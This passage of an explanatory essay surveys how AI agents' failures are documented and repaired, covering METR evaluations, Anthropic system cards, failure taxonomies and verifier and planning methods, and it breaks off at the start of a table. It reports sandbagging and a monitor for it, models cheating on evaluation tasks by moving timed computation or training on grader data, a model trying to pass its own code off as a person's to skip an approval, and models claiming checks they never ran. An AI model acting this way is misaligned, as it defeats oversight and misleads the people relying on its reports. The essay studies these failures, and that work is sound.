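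Margins also don't help if the model fails on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. A labeller may record a deliberate mistake as a real failure, and so count it as evidence of safety. For GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR looked for signs of sandbagging in 81 transcripts that included the model's reasoning. A monitor flagged seven, and people judged all seven to be false alarms. The same monitor had caught 79% of artificial examples in an earlier test. METR was also reassured that the score matched the trend and OpenAI's expectations, but it admitted that it might not find direct evidence even if the model were sandbagging.

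Evaluators can partly catch up with the models by setting harder tasks. For its September 2026 evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5, METR (2026) used five difficult tasks, including a contest to train a small language model quickly on a limited budget. Its November update, Newsroom America reports, added tasks that would take people far longer than the original ones, and models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A failure like that may well show a real inability, since it has no obvious fix. But when people have to judge the work, experts must read the results again after each attempted fix, so evaluators will probably try fewer fixes before they call the failure real.

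## Anthropic's system cards: described failures as the main evidence

When tests no longer show what a model can't do, a company's staff can still judge the model from working with it. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview relies mainly on such judgement and describes three failures to convey it. A system card describes a new model and the tests the company ran on it. Anthropic published this one in April but did not make the model generally available, largely because it was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws.

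Anthropic had to decide whether Mythos Preview had crossed the company's threshold for automated AI research. The threshold would be crossed if the model could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and research engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI could dramatically speed up the company's progress, for example by doubling its pace. The fear is a feedback loop in which AI helps build better AI, which then helps even more. Anthropic concluded that Mythos Preview had met neither condition, but with less confidence than for any earlier model.

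### Passing the rule-out tasks

Earlier cards relied on rule-out evaluations. If a model fails one of these tests, it is supposed to lack something that a dangerous ability requires. Anthropic gave the model small research tasks and judged its scores by how many hours a person would need to match them.

| Task | Claude Opus 4.6 | Mythos Preview | Human equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed up a low-level program (a "kernel") | 190× | 399× | 4× = 1 hour, 200× = 8 hours, 300× = 40 hours |
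| Forecast a time series (error, lower is better) | 5.8 | 4.55 | below 5.3 = 40 hours |
| Speed up the training of a small language model | 34× | 52× | above 4× = 4 to 8 hours |
| Train a four-legged robot | 21.0 | 30.9 | above 12 = 4 hours |
| Write a compiler (share of complex tests passed) | 65.8% | 77.2% | 90% = 40 hours |
| A second internal set of tasks | 0.612 | 0.65 | threshold of 0.6, no hours given |

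On the kernel task, Mythos Preview did better than Anthropic would expect from 40 hours of human work. It missed only the mark for the compiler task. (Anthropic writes that the model beat the top human marks on every task, but notes one exception in the caption under its table.) Passing these tasks only means that Anthropic can no longer point to a failure. It doesn't prove that the model can do a researcher's job, since the tasks are self-contained and have a clear score.

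The older model's kernel score shows that such a failure can disappear when the scaffold changes. Opus 4.6 reached 190× with the standard scaffold, just short of the eight-hour mark, and 427× with an experimental one, well past the 40-hour mark. Mythos Preview also found two new ways to cheat. It moved the computation out of the timed part of the program, and it trained its forecasting model on the grader's test data. Anthropic excluded those runs.

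### The three failures

In the first printed failure, a user asked the model for a tutorial on adapting optimisations for GPUs, the chips most commonly used for AI, to a different kind of chip. The model produced a long document with interactive figures. Its central thesis was irrelevant, because the model had never checked which method the company's production models used. The model withdrew another claim when the user asked for the reason behind it. The user then requested a "triple-check", which found four more bugs, including a function that the model had invented. Finally, the model mistook a training run's target for its progress so far and reported that the run was complete. Anthropic counts four independent factual errors over 38 turns, and the user had asked twice for fact-checking.

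Anthropic redacted the thesis, the method used in production, the claim the model retracted, and the step at which the training run supposedly ended. Readers can still see that the model wrote things down without checking them, but they can't tell whether an expert would have found the mistakes obvious.

In the second failure, a user and the model were simplifying a scaffold that inserted the word "Acknowledged." after certain messages. The user asked whether this filler was necessary, which depended on whether Anthropic's interface rejects two user messages in a row. The model correctly said that it doesn't, but made up an elaborate reason for the filler. It then reversed itself and insisted that the interface would return an error, citing outdated documentation from memory. The model could have checked with a single call, but it didn't run a test until the user asked for one, and the interface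 accepted both messages.

In the third, a user asked the model to make some code run faster. After finishing the real work, the model ran about 160 more experiments, most of them reruns of identical code with names such as "grind" and "finalgrind". It noted a stable median of about 7.58 microseconds, yet recorded one run of 7.473 microseconds as a new best. That run was 1.4% faster than the median, a difference of about two standard deviations. If the timings vary at random along a bell curve, 160 reruns of unchanged code have about a 97% chance of producing at least one result that good.

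### How Anthropic chose them

Anthropic used Claude to search internal problem reports for cases that were representative and straightforward to share. Claude also wrote summaries, which people then checked. The examples come from several versions of the model. Because the search covered only reports of problems, it can't show how often the model does the same work well.

Anthropic also surveyed 18 people about the model's strengths and limits. One thought it could already replace an entry-level research scientist or engineer, and four gave it a 50% chance of doing so after three months of work on its scaffold. Anthropic suspected that these numbers would fall if it discussed the question with the respondents, as had happened with the previous model, but it didn't do so. Discussion might clear up a misunderstanding about what replacing someone involves, but it might also lead people to drop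 an answer that their employer would find inconvenient.

The survey doesn't contradict Anthropic's conclusion, because the threshold concerns the whole research staff, including senior people. But the four who expected a better scaffold to make the difference questioned whether the model's limits would last even three months. The weaknesses staff reported included managing ambiguous week-long tasks, understanding the organisation's priorities, research taste, checking work and following instructions.

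Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer made the final decision, relying on conversations with employees and watching how research was going. The model had been in wide internal use for about six weeks. In the first week, several employees claimed that it had made a major research contribution on its own. Anthropic followed up each claim and found that the contribution was real but smaller than first claimed. In some cases, the model had reliably carried out a method that a person had specified.

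### From three examples to a profession

A few failures can support a claim this broad. To replace the entire research staff, a model has to do everything they do, so one serious weakness that affects all research work would disqualify it. Every research job includes checking whether statements are true. If Mythos Preview regularly fails to do that, three examples are enough to explain the problem.

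The described failures don't show that the model regularly fails, though. The card doesn't report how many tasks the model attempted or how many went wrong in these ways. It also doesn't compare the model with people, who misread progress reports and quote their best timing too. The claim that these failures are typical depends on Anthropic's word.

It is also unclear whether these failures reflect a limit of the model. METR's 2024 guidelines count submitting an unchecked answer with plenty of budget left as a spurious failure. The question about the filler looks like one of these, since the model answered correctly once someone told it to run a test. The tutorial is better evidence of a limit, because errors remained even though the user had asked for checks. An evaluator following METR's guidelines would run similar tasks again with an added instruction to verify claims, or with a second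 agent to check them.

Anthropic's answer is that several full-time employees had worked on such problems for months, and that it doesn't expect better elicitation or more persistent feedback to solve them in general. If so, these aren't easy fixes, whatever they look like on the page. This one statement therefore does much of the work in the argument, although Anthropic doesn't describe what those employees tried or how far each attempt got. (It also bears on whether publishing such failures would tell Anthropic anything new, a separate question.)

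An outside partner gave an early version of the model an unpublished machine-learning problem. The model rediscovered four of the five key insights, while Opus 4.6 found two. An experienced engineer would have needed several days to a week to find and implement the four insights, according to an estimate based on a simplified version of the task. The partner found that the model judged its own ideas poorly, tested its hypotheses too little and drew overconfident conclusions. Anthropic's staff saw much the same weaknesses. But the model was also short of time, so its failure to find the fifth insight is weak evidence of a limit on its ability.

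### Why the basis is hard to show

Anthropic says that its judgement is informed but "inherently difficult" to make legible. The model does very well on well-defined, easily verified tasks, which are the kind a formal test needs. Its remaining weaknesses show up in work where nobody can write down the right answer beforehand, such as deciding which experiment is worth running.

This is plausible, and the outside partner similarly warned that its task might be unusually easy to verify. But it also makes the claim hard to refute, because if the model passes a test, Anthropic can say that the test was too tidy to matter. The three printed failures are poor examples of the difficulty, since it would be easy to test whether a model tries a call before describing what it does, or whether it reports a median or a lucky minimum. Failures of taste and priorities, which are harder to test for, appear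 only as items in the survey.

### Could a narrow strength be enough?

The published failures are mainly evidence about the first condition, whether a model could replace the staff. A model that can't be trusted to work alone might still double the pace of research if it is exceptionally good at a few things and people catch its mistakes.

Anthropic considers this unlikely by default because so much talent and computing power already goes into improving models that a dramatic speed-up would need either very broad abilities or extreme ones in areas central to AI research. It expects that staff would easily notice extreme abilities. But the model scored far above the human marks on the kernel and training tasks in Anthropic's own table, which are close to the work of making AI research cheaper.

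Staff put their own productivity with Mythos Preview at about four times what it would be with no AI. Anthropic replies that productivity on individual tasks doesn't turn directly into progress, because researchers also need computing power to try ideas at scale. It estimates that overall progress was running at less than twice the normal pace, and that doubling it would take a productivity gain about ten times larger. If progress rises as a fixed power of productivity,

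progress = productivity^a

then 40^a = 2, which makes a about 0.19, and a fourfold gain speeds up progress by a factor of about 1.3. The result depends heavily on a, which Anthropic doesn't print.

One measure did show acceleration. Anthropic combines scores from many benchmarks into a single index of ability, and the index had recently risen between 1.86 and 4.3 times as fast as before, depending on where the company divided the two periods. Anthropic attributes the faster rise to advances by human researchers. It interviewed the people involved, who said AI had not helped them significantly. It calls their accounts its most direct evidence but also the evidence it can least substantiate in public, because the details are sensitive, though it gave outside reviewers more information.

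Later evidence suggests that the second condition deserved more attention than the first. METR estimated that the pace of Anthropic's research had roughly doubled by October. That estimate is uncertain and is weak evidence about whether Anthropic was right in April, but it suggests that a company can come close to meeting the second condition while its models still make the kinds of mistake that rule out the first.

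### Five failures and a denominator

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two versions of one model released in June, fixes part of the April argument. Anthropic took 886 everyday uses of a nearly finished version, had Claude pick out the problems, and grouped similar ones. It printed one example from each of five groups, along with the group's size.

| Printed failure | Similar cases in 886 uses |
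|---|---|
| Called a software release healthy after checking for only one type of error, then underestimated the number of errors by a factor of 20 | 41 (4.6%) |
| Told a user that it had verified a rebuilt report from end to end without running it; the report failed at once | 16 (1.8%) |
| Tried to record its own code as a person's, so that the code would need one approval instead of two; a permission check stopped it | 9 (1.0%) |
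| Built a screenshot tool that risked taking over the user's browser during a video meeting, when its notes already held a better method | 4 (0.5%) |
| Reported a security flaw on the strength of a test that it never ran | 3 (0.3%) |

These groups cover at most 8% of the uses. A user who gave the model 20 such jobs a day would get an unverified guess about once a day. That seems too often for a colleague who works unsupervised, but there is no comparable figure for people doing the same jobs.

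One of Claude's two instructions for finding problems was to look for issues that were unambiguous and seemed "fixable", and the other was to look for mistakes that no competent employee would make. Anthropic treats the resulting examples as a significant reason to think that the model can't replace its staff. But METR tells evaluators to repair failures that have an easy fix before drawing any conclusion. Anthropic doesn't specify in the card what kind of fix it meant, and it may have meant further training, which can take months.

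The four ordinary sessions in the same card are better evidence that errors are common than the five failures are, because they were not chosen for their errors. A model graded transcripts for the value of the work, and Anthropic chose sessions that scored near the middle in three categories of research and engineering. All four went well overall, but three contained a mistake. In one of these, the model overwrote a change made by a parallel session and said its code was verified, although it had edited the code since last running it.

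The June card also reports that Claude Opus 4.8 sped up the training of a small language model by a factor of 33, compared with 51 for the older Opus 4.7. The transcripts showed that Opus 4.8 usually stopped after one round of follow-up improvements and judged the result good enough. Its best attempts came close to the older model's best, so Anthropic thought that it had the ability but used it less consistently. A reader who saw only the scores would have concluded that Opus 4.8 was less able.

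Those scores come from a rerun that Anthropic did after finding that the speed-up had depended on which processor each run happened to get. The corrected figure for Mythos Preview was 61×. The June card lists the model's earlier published figure as 42×, but the April card has 52×.

METR tested the new model on 38 of its hardest software tasks. It couldn't establish an upper limit on the model's abilities, but thought the model probably couldn't automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks. It saw the model misread subtle instructions and, on an open-ended research task, focus on the wrong measures of success.

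### Fewer printed examples

Anthropic doesn't make the full argument for every model. In its May *System Card* for Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic (2026) reasoned that the model didn't go beyond the company's most capable one. In June, it cleared Claude Sonnet 5 because that model did worse than Mythos 5 on every automated evaluation (Anthropic, 2026). These comparisons save work, but any mistake about the stronger model carries over to the weaker ones.

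| Model, 2026 | Failures printed in the section on AI research | Rule-out tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, April | three, partly redacted | run, no longer relied on |
| Fable 5 and Mythos 5, June | five, with counts | run, no longer relied on |
| Opus 5, July | none | run, no longer relied on |
| Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, September | none, only a general description | not run |

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 again bases its conclusion mainly on daily use, but this time gives no examples from that use. The most informative failure is in the chapter on biological weapons. Anthropic gave models 24 hours and $10,000 to design 30 proteins that would bind to one muscle-regulating protein but not to a nearly identical one. Mythos 5 produced all 30. An early version of Opus 5 produced 17 unranked designs in one of its two runs and none in the other, where it produced no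 output for the last eight hours. It repeatedly got stuck checking its own work.

This is the reverse of the April failures, in which the model checked too little. METR would probably call it a trade-off, because an instruction to check more would help with the April failures and make this one worse. Anthropic had only one run of Mythos 5 to compare with two of Opus 5, and the two ran at different effort settings, so the experiment can't show how often this happens.

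Anthropic again collected failures from internal use for its September *System Card* (2026) on Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, but chose not to quote any. The card describes the remaining weaknesses as more modest than those of some earlier models. The model still states guesses as facts when it could easily check them, exaggerates how complete its work is and ignores important instructions. It also repeats actions that aren't working. Reckless actions have become rarer, which Anthropic credits partly to better behaviour and partly to tighter controls on destructive tools. The largest group of these incidents now involves Claude destroying its own work.

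Anthropic replaced the old rule-out tasks with CoBench, a test of problems that its engineers had already solved. The model gets the company's code, logs and internal messages as they stood at an earlier date and has to find the cause of a fault. Another model grades its answer against the cause that the engineers identified. Anthropic believes that a model able to replace its research staff would score at least 85%, and Mythos 5.1 scored below that. Readers can therefore examine part of the April judgement, since the problems come from ordinary work and have known answers. But the 85% is Anthropic's own estimate, and finding the cause of a known fault is a narrower job than deciding what to research.

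METR's statement in the September card partly supports Anthropic's conclusion. METR found Mythos 5.1 below expert level on the two tasks that needed the most judgement, and suspected that staff had overestimated their fourfold productivity gain in April. But the model did markedly better than Fable 5 and Opus 5 in a contest to train a small language model quickly. METR thought this was consistent with above-trend progress in skills that matter for AI research, though Anthropic might have trained its models for similar tasks. It suspected that those skills alone wouldn't be enough for a drastic speed-up.

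Mythos 5.1 also scored slightly below Opus 5 on CoBench, although Anthropic's staff found it somewhat more useful for this sort of work. Anthropic suggests the test may be at fault, because Mythos 5.1 tends to run shorter investigations on it. That may well be right, but outsiders have only the staff's impression to go on, without examples to support it.

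## How a failure analysis is turned into a repair

Outside its safety evaluations, Anthropic reads failed runs to find out what to change. Its *Effective harnesses for long-running agents* (2025) covers agents that build software over hours or days. A model can process only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window, and most large projects don't fit in it. The agent therefore works in sessions, each starting with no memory of the one before. Anthropic compares this to engineers working in shifts, where each arrives knowing nothing about the last shift.

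Agents failed at this in a few recurring ways, and the engineers added a component to the scaffold for each. The table pairs each failure with its component, following the summaries in ZenML's *Long-Running Agent Harness for Multi-Context Software Development* and by JR Academy (a training company).

| Failure | What happens | Component |
|---|---|---|
| Attempting everything at once | The session runs out of room with the product half built | A list of features, from which the agent takes one per session |
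| Declaring the project finished too early | A later session sees a lot of existing work and stops | The same list, which the agent may tick off but not rewrite |
| Not testing end to end | The small tests pass, but a user can't complete a task | A tool that operates the product through a web browser |
| Starting from zero | The agent rereads the code and guesses what is done | A progress log and a history of changes |
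| Building on a broken product | New code hides an existing fault | A start-up script and a quick test at the start of each session |

One model can fill both roles. Its instructions for the first session are to set up the project and write the feature list, which often has more than 200 items. Its instructions for each later session are to build one feature and leave the code in working order. If the sales agent from the first section had worked from such a list, "total matches the ledger" would still have been open when it declared the task complete.

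Anthropic later wrote that this work had taken Claude "well above baseline" before progress stalled. It gave no figure, so outsiders can't tell how much each component helped.

### An agent that marks its own work

A follow-up post that Anthropic published in March 2026 deals with a failure the first scaffold hadn't addressed. Agents praise their own work, even when a person can see that it is mediocre. The engineer who wrote the post found it much easier to make a separate evaluator sceptical than to make an agent critical of its own output. The new scaffold therefore divides the job among three agents:

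1. The planner expands a request of one to four sentences into a full specification. It stays general about technical details, because a wrong detail at this stage would spread into everything that follows.
2. Before each chunk of work, the generator proposes what to build and how to check it. The evaluator reviews the proposal and the two revise it until they agree. One of these contracts had 27 criteria.
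3. The generator writes the code.
4. The evaluator opens the running application in a browser and clicks through it as a user would. It grades functionality, product depth, visual design and code quality.
5. If any grade falls below a fixed minimum, the chunk fails and the generator gets a detailed account of the faults.

At first the evaluator found real faults but rationalized approving the work anyway, and it rarely tested unusual cases. The engineer read its logs, identified judgements they disagreed with, and rewrote its instructions to correct them. After several rounds, the grading seemed reasonable, though the evaluator still missed bugs in features it hadn't tested thoroughly.

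To compare the scaffold with a single agent, the engineer gave both the same one-sentence request for a program that makes retro video games. Both ran on Claude Opus 4.5. The single agent's game didn't respond to the controls. The three-agent scaffold cost over 20 times as much and produced a playable game, although one level contained a wall too high to jump.

That is one request, judged by the person who built the scaffold, and it doesn't show what a single agent could have done with 20 times the budget. Some of the benefit may also come from the written grading criteria alone. In an earlier web design experiment, the generator's first drafts were noticeably better once it had the criteria, before the evaluator had criticised anything.

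The engineer later tried to simplify the scaffold. Cutting it back drastically made the results worse and didn't show which parts mattered, so the engineer removed one component at a time instead. By then, a newer model had made some components unnecessary. The engineer kept the planner because without it the generator started building at once and produced an application with fewer features. The engineer also kept the evaluator. When the engineer asked for a music production program, which took about four hours and cost $124, the evaluator found that the record button did nothing and that users couldn't drag clips along the timeline.

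### Where 2,518 runs went wrong

Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026) went from diagnosis to repair on a much larger scale in *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, and measured the result. They collected 2,518 agent runs: 1,851 on command-line tasks, 565 on software repairs and 102 on biological data analysis. Two people independently looked for the first mistake in every run, and a third settled disagreements. The first two people's agreement (kappa) was 0.77 on whether a run contained a mistake and 0.73 on which step contained the first one.

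A step counts as a mistake if the agent commits to something that is wrong given the evidence it has at that point and that leads away from a solution. A model judge sorted 6,967 such mistakes, all from the software and command-line runs, using a codebook of 88 categories, ten of which never occurred. Two judges agreed fairly well on which of ten broad families a mistake belonged to (0.66) but poorly on the exact category (0.30), so Rahman and colleagues draw their conclusions from the families.

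The judge also classified each mistake as a root error, which starts a new problem, or a cascade, which follows from an earlier mistake.

| Family | Share of mistakes | Root errors within the family | Typical mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action | 45.1% | 35% | Running an invalid command |
| Planning | 24.0% | 46% | Choosing a strategy that can't work |
| Reasoning | 10.8% | 69% | Assuming something untrue about the code |
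| Tools and environment | 6.9% | 75% | Relying on software that isn't installed |
| Metacognition | 4.3% | 19% | Recognising trouble but carrying on |
| Termination | 2.7% | 62% | Announcing completion too early |
| Verification | 2.6% | 43% | Testing the wrong thing |
| Perception | 1.5% | 51% | Overlooking information in the output |
| Memory | 1.2% | 74% | Forgetting a goal the agent had set itself |
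| Output | 0.9% | 68% | Reporting a wrong number |

The sales agent shows why the difference matters for repair. It overlooked the message "0 rows read" and, as a result, reran its script three times. Preventing the reruns would still have left it with the wrong total. But someone counting mistakes might start there, because they would record three repeated actions and only one overlooked message.

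Rahman and colleagues conclude that failures start with faults in reasoning and planning, and that faulty actions are mostly symptoms. Their data on first mistakes support this, since reasoning and planning account for 46% of them and actions for 24%. But the action family is so large that it still contains about 1,100 of the roughly 3,160 root errors, more than any other family, so work on invalid commands is still worthwhile.

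### Noticing is not enough

After their first mistake, agents failed to solve the task in 69.5% of runs. They never acknowledged the mistake in 38.5% of runs and kept acting without correcting it in 72.6%. When agents did notice the mistake, an error message had usually prompted them, and they caught it unprompted in only about one run in seven.

The 69.5% mostly reflects command-line tasks, which make up about three quarters of the runs with a first mistake. After going wrong, agents solved only 19% of those tasks but 72% of the software repairs, probably because software projects come with tests. Tests expose a mistake even if the agent misses it in its reasoning, and they confirm when it is fixed.

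Noticing a mistake made almost no difference to whether the agent recovered. Within each kind of task, the recovery rates of agents that noticed and agents that didn't were within two percentage points of each other. This counts against the easiest repair, an instruction to stop and reflect, and in favour of giving the agent something to test its work against. It also casts doubt on Rahman and colleagues' hope that a monitor could rescue runs by flagging mistakes as they happen. They didn't test this idea, and an agent that receives a warning may still not know what to do about it.

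Mistakes also cluster. On software tasks, an agent's next step was wrong 3.0% of the time after a correct step and 40.4% of the time after a wrong one. On command-line tasks, the figures were 5.3% and 58.1%. Rahman and colleagues interpret this as one error leading to the next. Some of the clustering is probably due to task difficulty, since runs on hard tasks would contain more wrong steps even if no error caused another.

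About 43% of the failed runs went wrong gradually, with no single mistake that decided the outcome, so a repair that targets the first mistake can't help them. The preprint also still has placeholders for some of the recovery results, and Rahman and colleagues call the recovery figures directional.

### Choosing among attempts

The same study's repair is Scout, a small verifier model (4 billion parameters) that reads a transcript and labels each step correct or incorrect. The best of six large general-purpose models found the exact first mistake in only 27% of the failed software runs and 32% of the failed command-line runs.

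Rahman and colleagues trained Scout on 1,904 transcripts whose steps people had labelled. They first had another model write out the reasoning behind each label, and Scout learned to imitate it. They then used reinforcement learning, in which Scout wrote its own analyses and earned a reward for matching the labels. On failed runs, 70% of the reward came from

R = (share of correct steps left alone) × (share of mistakes caught)

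and the rest from a correct verdict on the whole run. Multiplying the two shares closes a loophole. Suppose a run has 30 steps, 3 of them wrong. A lazy verifier that calls every step correct leaves all 27 correct steps alone and catches no mistakes. If the reward were the average of the two shares, it would earn 0.5 for no work. Under multiplication it earns 0. A verifier that catches 2 of the 3 mistakes and wrongly flags 3 correct steps earns 0.89 × 0.67, or about 0.59.

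To improve an agent, the researchers took several of its attempts at each task, had Scout rate them, and kept the one rated most likely to be correct.

| Test | One attempt by Claude Opus 4.6 | Scout chooses | Gemini 3.1 Pro chooses | Gemini 3 Flash chooses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 (89 command-line tasks) | 81.8% | 90.2% | 84.3% | 80.9% |
| SWE-bench Verified (500 software repairs) | 75.6% | 78.0% | 75.8% | 77.4% |

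The last two columns are the control. Every verifier chose from the same attempts, so Scout's lead can't come from having more of them. The lead is large on command-line tasks but small on software repairs, where Scout beat Gemini 3 Flash by the equivalent of three tasks.

Scout's training data included many command-line runs. Rahman and colleagues removed overlap between training and test data for a separate test of finding mistakes, but don't report doing so for this test. The cleanest result is therefore in biology, which they kept out of the training entirely. Choosing with Scout raised success there from 50.1% to 53.2%. The comparison also lacks a verifier of the same size trained only on which runs passed, so it doesn't show how much marking the mistaken step helps.

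This method discards bad attempts and, strictly speaking, repairs nothing. If every attempt fails, there is no good one to choose. The method also requires several runs for each answer.

### Does the diagnosis cause the improvement?

An agent may do better after a failure analysis simply because it gets another try or a longer prompt. In *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (2025), Cemri, Pan and colleagues dealt with part of this problem by keeping the model fixed and changing only the system around it. They read runs from seven systems in which several agents work together and sorted the failures into 14 types. According to the summary of their counts in *Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), 42% of failures concerned the specification of the task or roles, 37% poor coordination between agents, and 21% inadequate checking.

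The researchers then tried repairs on ChatDev, in which agents play the staff of a software company. Clearer role descriptions raised its success rate by 9.4 percentage points. Adding a verification step raised it by 15.6 points, even though that step targeted the least common group of failures. A repair may not work even when the diagnosis is right. On a second system, AG2, the researchers ran 200 exercises six times, and one of their changes made no significant difference (p = 0.4, meaning that chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about 40% of the time).

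*AgentDebug* tests diagnosis more directly, because it finds the step that caused a failure, gives the agent feedback on the error and lets it try again. Its developers compared its diagnoses with expert annotations of 200 failed runs, 100 from a simulated household and 50 each from online shopping and general assistant tasks. It identified the right step 17% more accurately than the strongest alternative. Task success rose by a relative 26%, so an agent that had passed 40% of its tasks would pass about 50%.

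An agent sometimes succeeds on a second attempt without any advice, so a retry guided by a diagnosis should be compared with other kinds of retry. *AgentDebugX*, an open-source toolkit from July 2026, was tested this way on an agent's 73 failures in GAIA, a set of assistant tasks. One rerun guided by the toolkit's diagnosis fixed 13 of the failures, while three self-correction methods fixed 4 to 6 each. The toolkit raised overall accuracy from 55.8% to 63.6%. The best self-correction method would have raised it to about 59.4%, given the 165 tasks that those percentages imply, so roughly half of the gain seems to come from better diagnosis. The other 60 failures remained, and outside a benchmark there is no answer key to show which runs need repeating.

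### Looking ahead

In January 2026, Wang, Wu and colleagues tested a cause of failure directly in *Why Reasoning Fails to Plan*, instead of inferring it from transcripts. They suspected that agents fail at long tasks because they choose whichever next step looks best. To test this, they had agents answer questions by moving through a network of linked facts. Every network contained a route to the answer and the agents could see their available moves, so a lack of information couldn't explain the failures.

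A step-by-step agent in state s picks the action a with the highest immediate score, r(s, a). A planning agent picks the action with the highest total over the steps that follow:

total = r(s₀, a₀) + r(s₁, a₁) + r(s₂, a₂) + …

If an agent has two possible moves, the first might score 0.9 and lead to two moves worth 0.1 each, for a total of 1.1. The second might score 0.5 and lead to two moves worth 0.8 each, for a total of 2.1. The step-by-step agent takes the first because its immediate score is higher. The researchers call this a myopic trap.

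FLARE, a planning method, simulates routes three moves deep and has a model compare their outcomes. It credits each outcome to the moves that led there, takes only the best next move, then plans again from the new position.

| Strategy | Took a trap at the first step | Average step of first error | Recovered after first error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step by step | 55.6% | 1.6 | 5.4% |
| Beam search | 71.9% | 2.0 | 11.4% |
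| Simple lookahead | 23.6% | 2.8 | 22.4% |
| FLARE | 17.8% | 3.2 | 29.7% |

Beam search served as a control to test whether extra effort alone helps. It keeps several routes open but ranks them by the same immediate scores as the step-by-step agent, and it fell into traps even more often. On the hardest set of questions, average accuracy across several models was 59.8% for the step-by-step agent, 63.3% with beam search, 66.5% with simple lookahead and 71.8% with FLARE.

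The researchers also forced the agent's first move. All the strategies did about equally well when that move was correct, and all of them failed when it was a trap. This is much stronger evidence of a cause than a label somebody assigns afterwards. It also suggests lookahead works mainly by preventing bad mistakes, since even a planning agent couldn't get out of a trap. The recovery rates in the table cover different sets of errors, and FLARE's errors may have been easier to undo.

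Real agents usually can't preview their actions this way. An agent that deletes a file, for example, sees the consequences only afterward. On ALFWorld, a simulated household where the agent has less complete information, FLARE still raised success from 61.3% to 77.8%. It repaired one weakness, but most of the remaining failures were two of the most familiar kinds, looping and stopping too early.

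### Scaffolds that revise themselves

For all of these repairs, people first decided what was wrong. The *Meta-Harness* experiment, described earlier, automates that step as well. A model reads the records of earlier versions of a scaffold, proposes a new version, tests it and adds the results to the records for the next round.

*ProbeAgent* (2026) automates the search for failures. It explains why an agent failed, then uses the explanation to write new tests that should trigger the same fault. For example, one agent analyses data and another queries a database, but neither exports the file it was supposed to produce. An engineer who recognises that both agents did the computation but failed to deliver the result can fix both with one final check.

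AgentDebugX has an optional "Error Hub" where users can share failures, along with their diagnoses and repairs, after removing sensitive details. Other users' agents can consult these records when something goes wrong. The hub lets a repair pass from one agent to another with little human work, though unlike Meta-Harness, it doesn't rewrite the scaffold.

### The name, the count or the marked step

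Sometimes the name of a failure is enough to suggest a repair. An engineer who hears that agents declare projects finished too early can think of giving them a feature list without reading any transcripts. Names help most when they correspond to different repairs. *Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* describes a taxonomy by Greyling that sorts failures by the part of the scaffold an engineer would need to change. *AgentRx* (2026), a diagnostic tool from Microsoft, includes a checklist with questions such as whether the agent had all the information it needed and whether any available tool could do what the user asked. If no tool could, someone has to build one, because better instructions won't help.

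The frequency of a failure was a poor guide to what to repair. In Cemri and colleagues' experiment, addressing the least common group of failures led to the larger gain, and in Rahman and colleagues' data the most common family consists mostly of symptoms. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) applied Cemri and colleagues' categories to successful runs as well as failed ones. Repeated steps were more common than incorrect verification (15.7% against 9.1%), but incorrect verification best distinguished failed runs from successful ones. For one model, it appeared in 66% of failed runs and 14% of successful ones. Such a comparison can help an engineer decide what to repair, whereas counting failures alone may draw attention to harmless behavior.

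The repairs with measured gains relied mostly on marking the step that went wrong. Scout was trained only on labels marking each step as correct or incorrect, so the 88 categories played no part in its training. AgentDebug and AgentDebugX send the agent back with an explanation of a particular step. Anthropic's engineer tuned the evaluator using individual bad judgements. *Aegis* (2025), a study of 142 failed runs, also recorded the first subtask that failed, because retrieving the wrong data early on makes every later step wrong.

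Names and counts may still be useful. Cemri and colleagues got their gains from broad categories, and none of these studies gave engineers the same failures at different levels of detail to see which level led to the best repairs. Meta-Harness came closest and found that full transcripts worked best, but a model made the repairs instead of engineers.

### Repairs anyone can copy

Most of the repairs above change the scaffold. Anyone who can run an agent can add a feature list, a browser test or a second agent to check the work. Osmani says in *Long-running Agents* that a working version takes an evening to build, with a short script and a task-list file, though making it secure and reliable takes longer. ClawHub's *long-running-agent-harness* packages the workflow from Anthropic's post so users can install it with one command.

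Other repairs change the model itself, which requires computing power, many examples and access to the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training). Rahman and colleagues suggest that developers could use step labels for this, rewarding an agent for each correct step instead of only for the final result. Only the developer can retrain a closed model such as Claude in this way. Retraining can fix the weakness for every customer at once, while a scaffold repair helps only those who adopt it.

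Training doesn't always give a large advantage. On the household tasks, an agent trained by reinforcement learning succeeded 77.4% of the time, and FLARE reached 77.8% without changing the model. However, FLARE needs extra computation on every task, whereas training builds the improvement into the model.

Scout falls between the two. It requires training, but it is small and leaves the agent unchanged, so it can improve a closed model without access to the model's weights. Rahman and colleagues trained it mostly on agent runs that other researchers had already released, then released their own labels, training recipe and verifier. A small company could therefore use Scout as it is, or train a similar verifier on its own agent's failures.

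## How quickly documented failures have disappeared

Developers have removed some of their repairs because newer models no longer made the mistakes those repairs addressed. An inability argument based on those mistakes would have stopped being valid at the same time. The speed of this change is hard to estimate, partly because people mean different things by saying a failure has disappeared.

People who say a documented failure has disappeared may mean that agents fail in that way less often on the same tasks, or that it makes up a smaller share of the failures that remain. An engineer may mean that the scaffold works equally well without the component that guarded against it.

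The rate and the share can tell different stories. Suppose an agent fails 80 of 100 tasks, and 26% of those failures are early stops. Its successor fails 40 of the same tasks, and 50% of those failures are early stops. The share has almost doubled, but the number of early stops has barely changed:

early stops per 100 tasks = failures × share

That gives 80 × 0.26 = 21 for the old agent and 40 × 0.50 = 20 for the new one. Most published taxonomies report only each category's share of failures, so when a share rises, a reader can't tell whether those failures became more common or just declined less than the others.

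Removing a component without hurting performance does not prove that the agent has stopped making the mistakes the component was meant to prevent. Another component may now catch them, or the remaining mistakes may do less harm than the overhead of preventing them.

### From GPT-4 to o1

The best early comparison is in METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025). The researchers randomly sampled failed runs by two agents, read the transcripts and assigned each run to a single category. One agent used GPT-4 1106, which OpenAI released in November 2023. The other used o1, released 13 months later, in December 2024.

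| Why the run failed | GPT-4 1106 | o1 |
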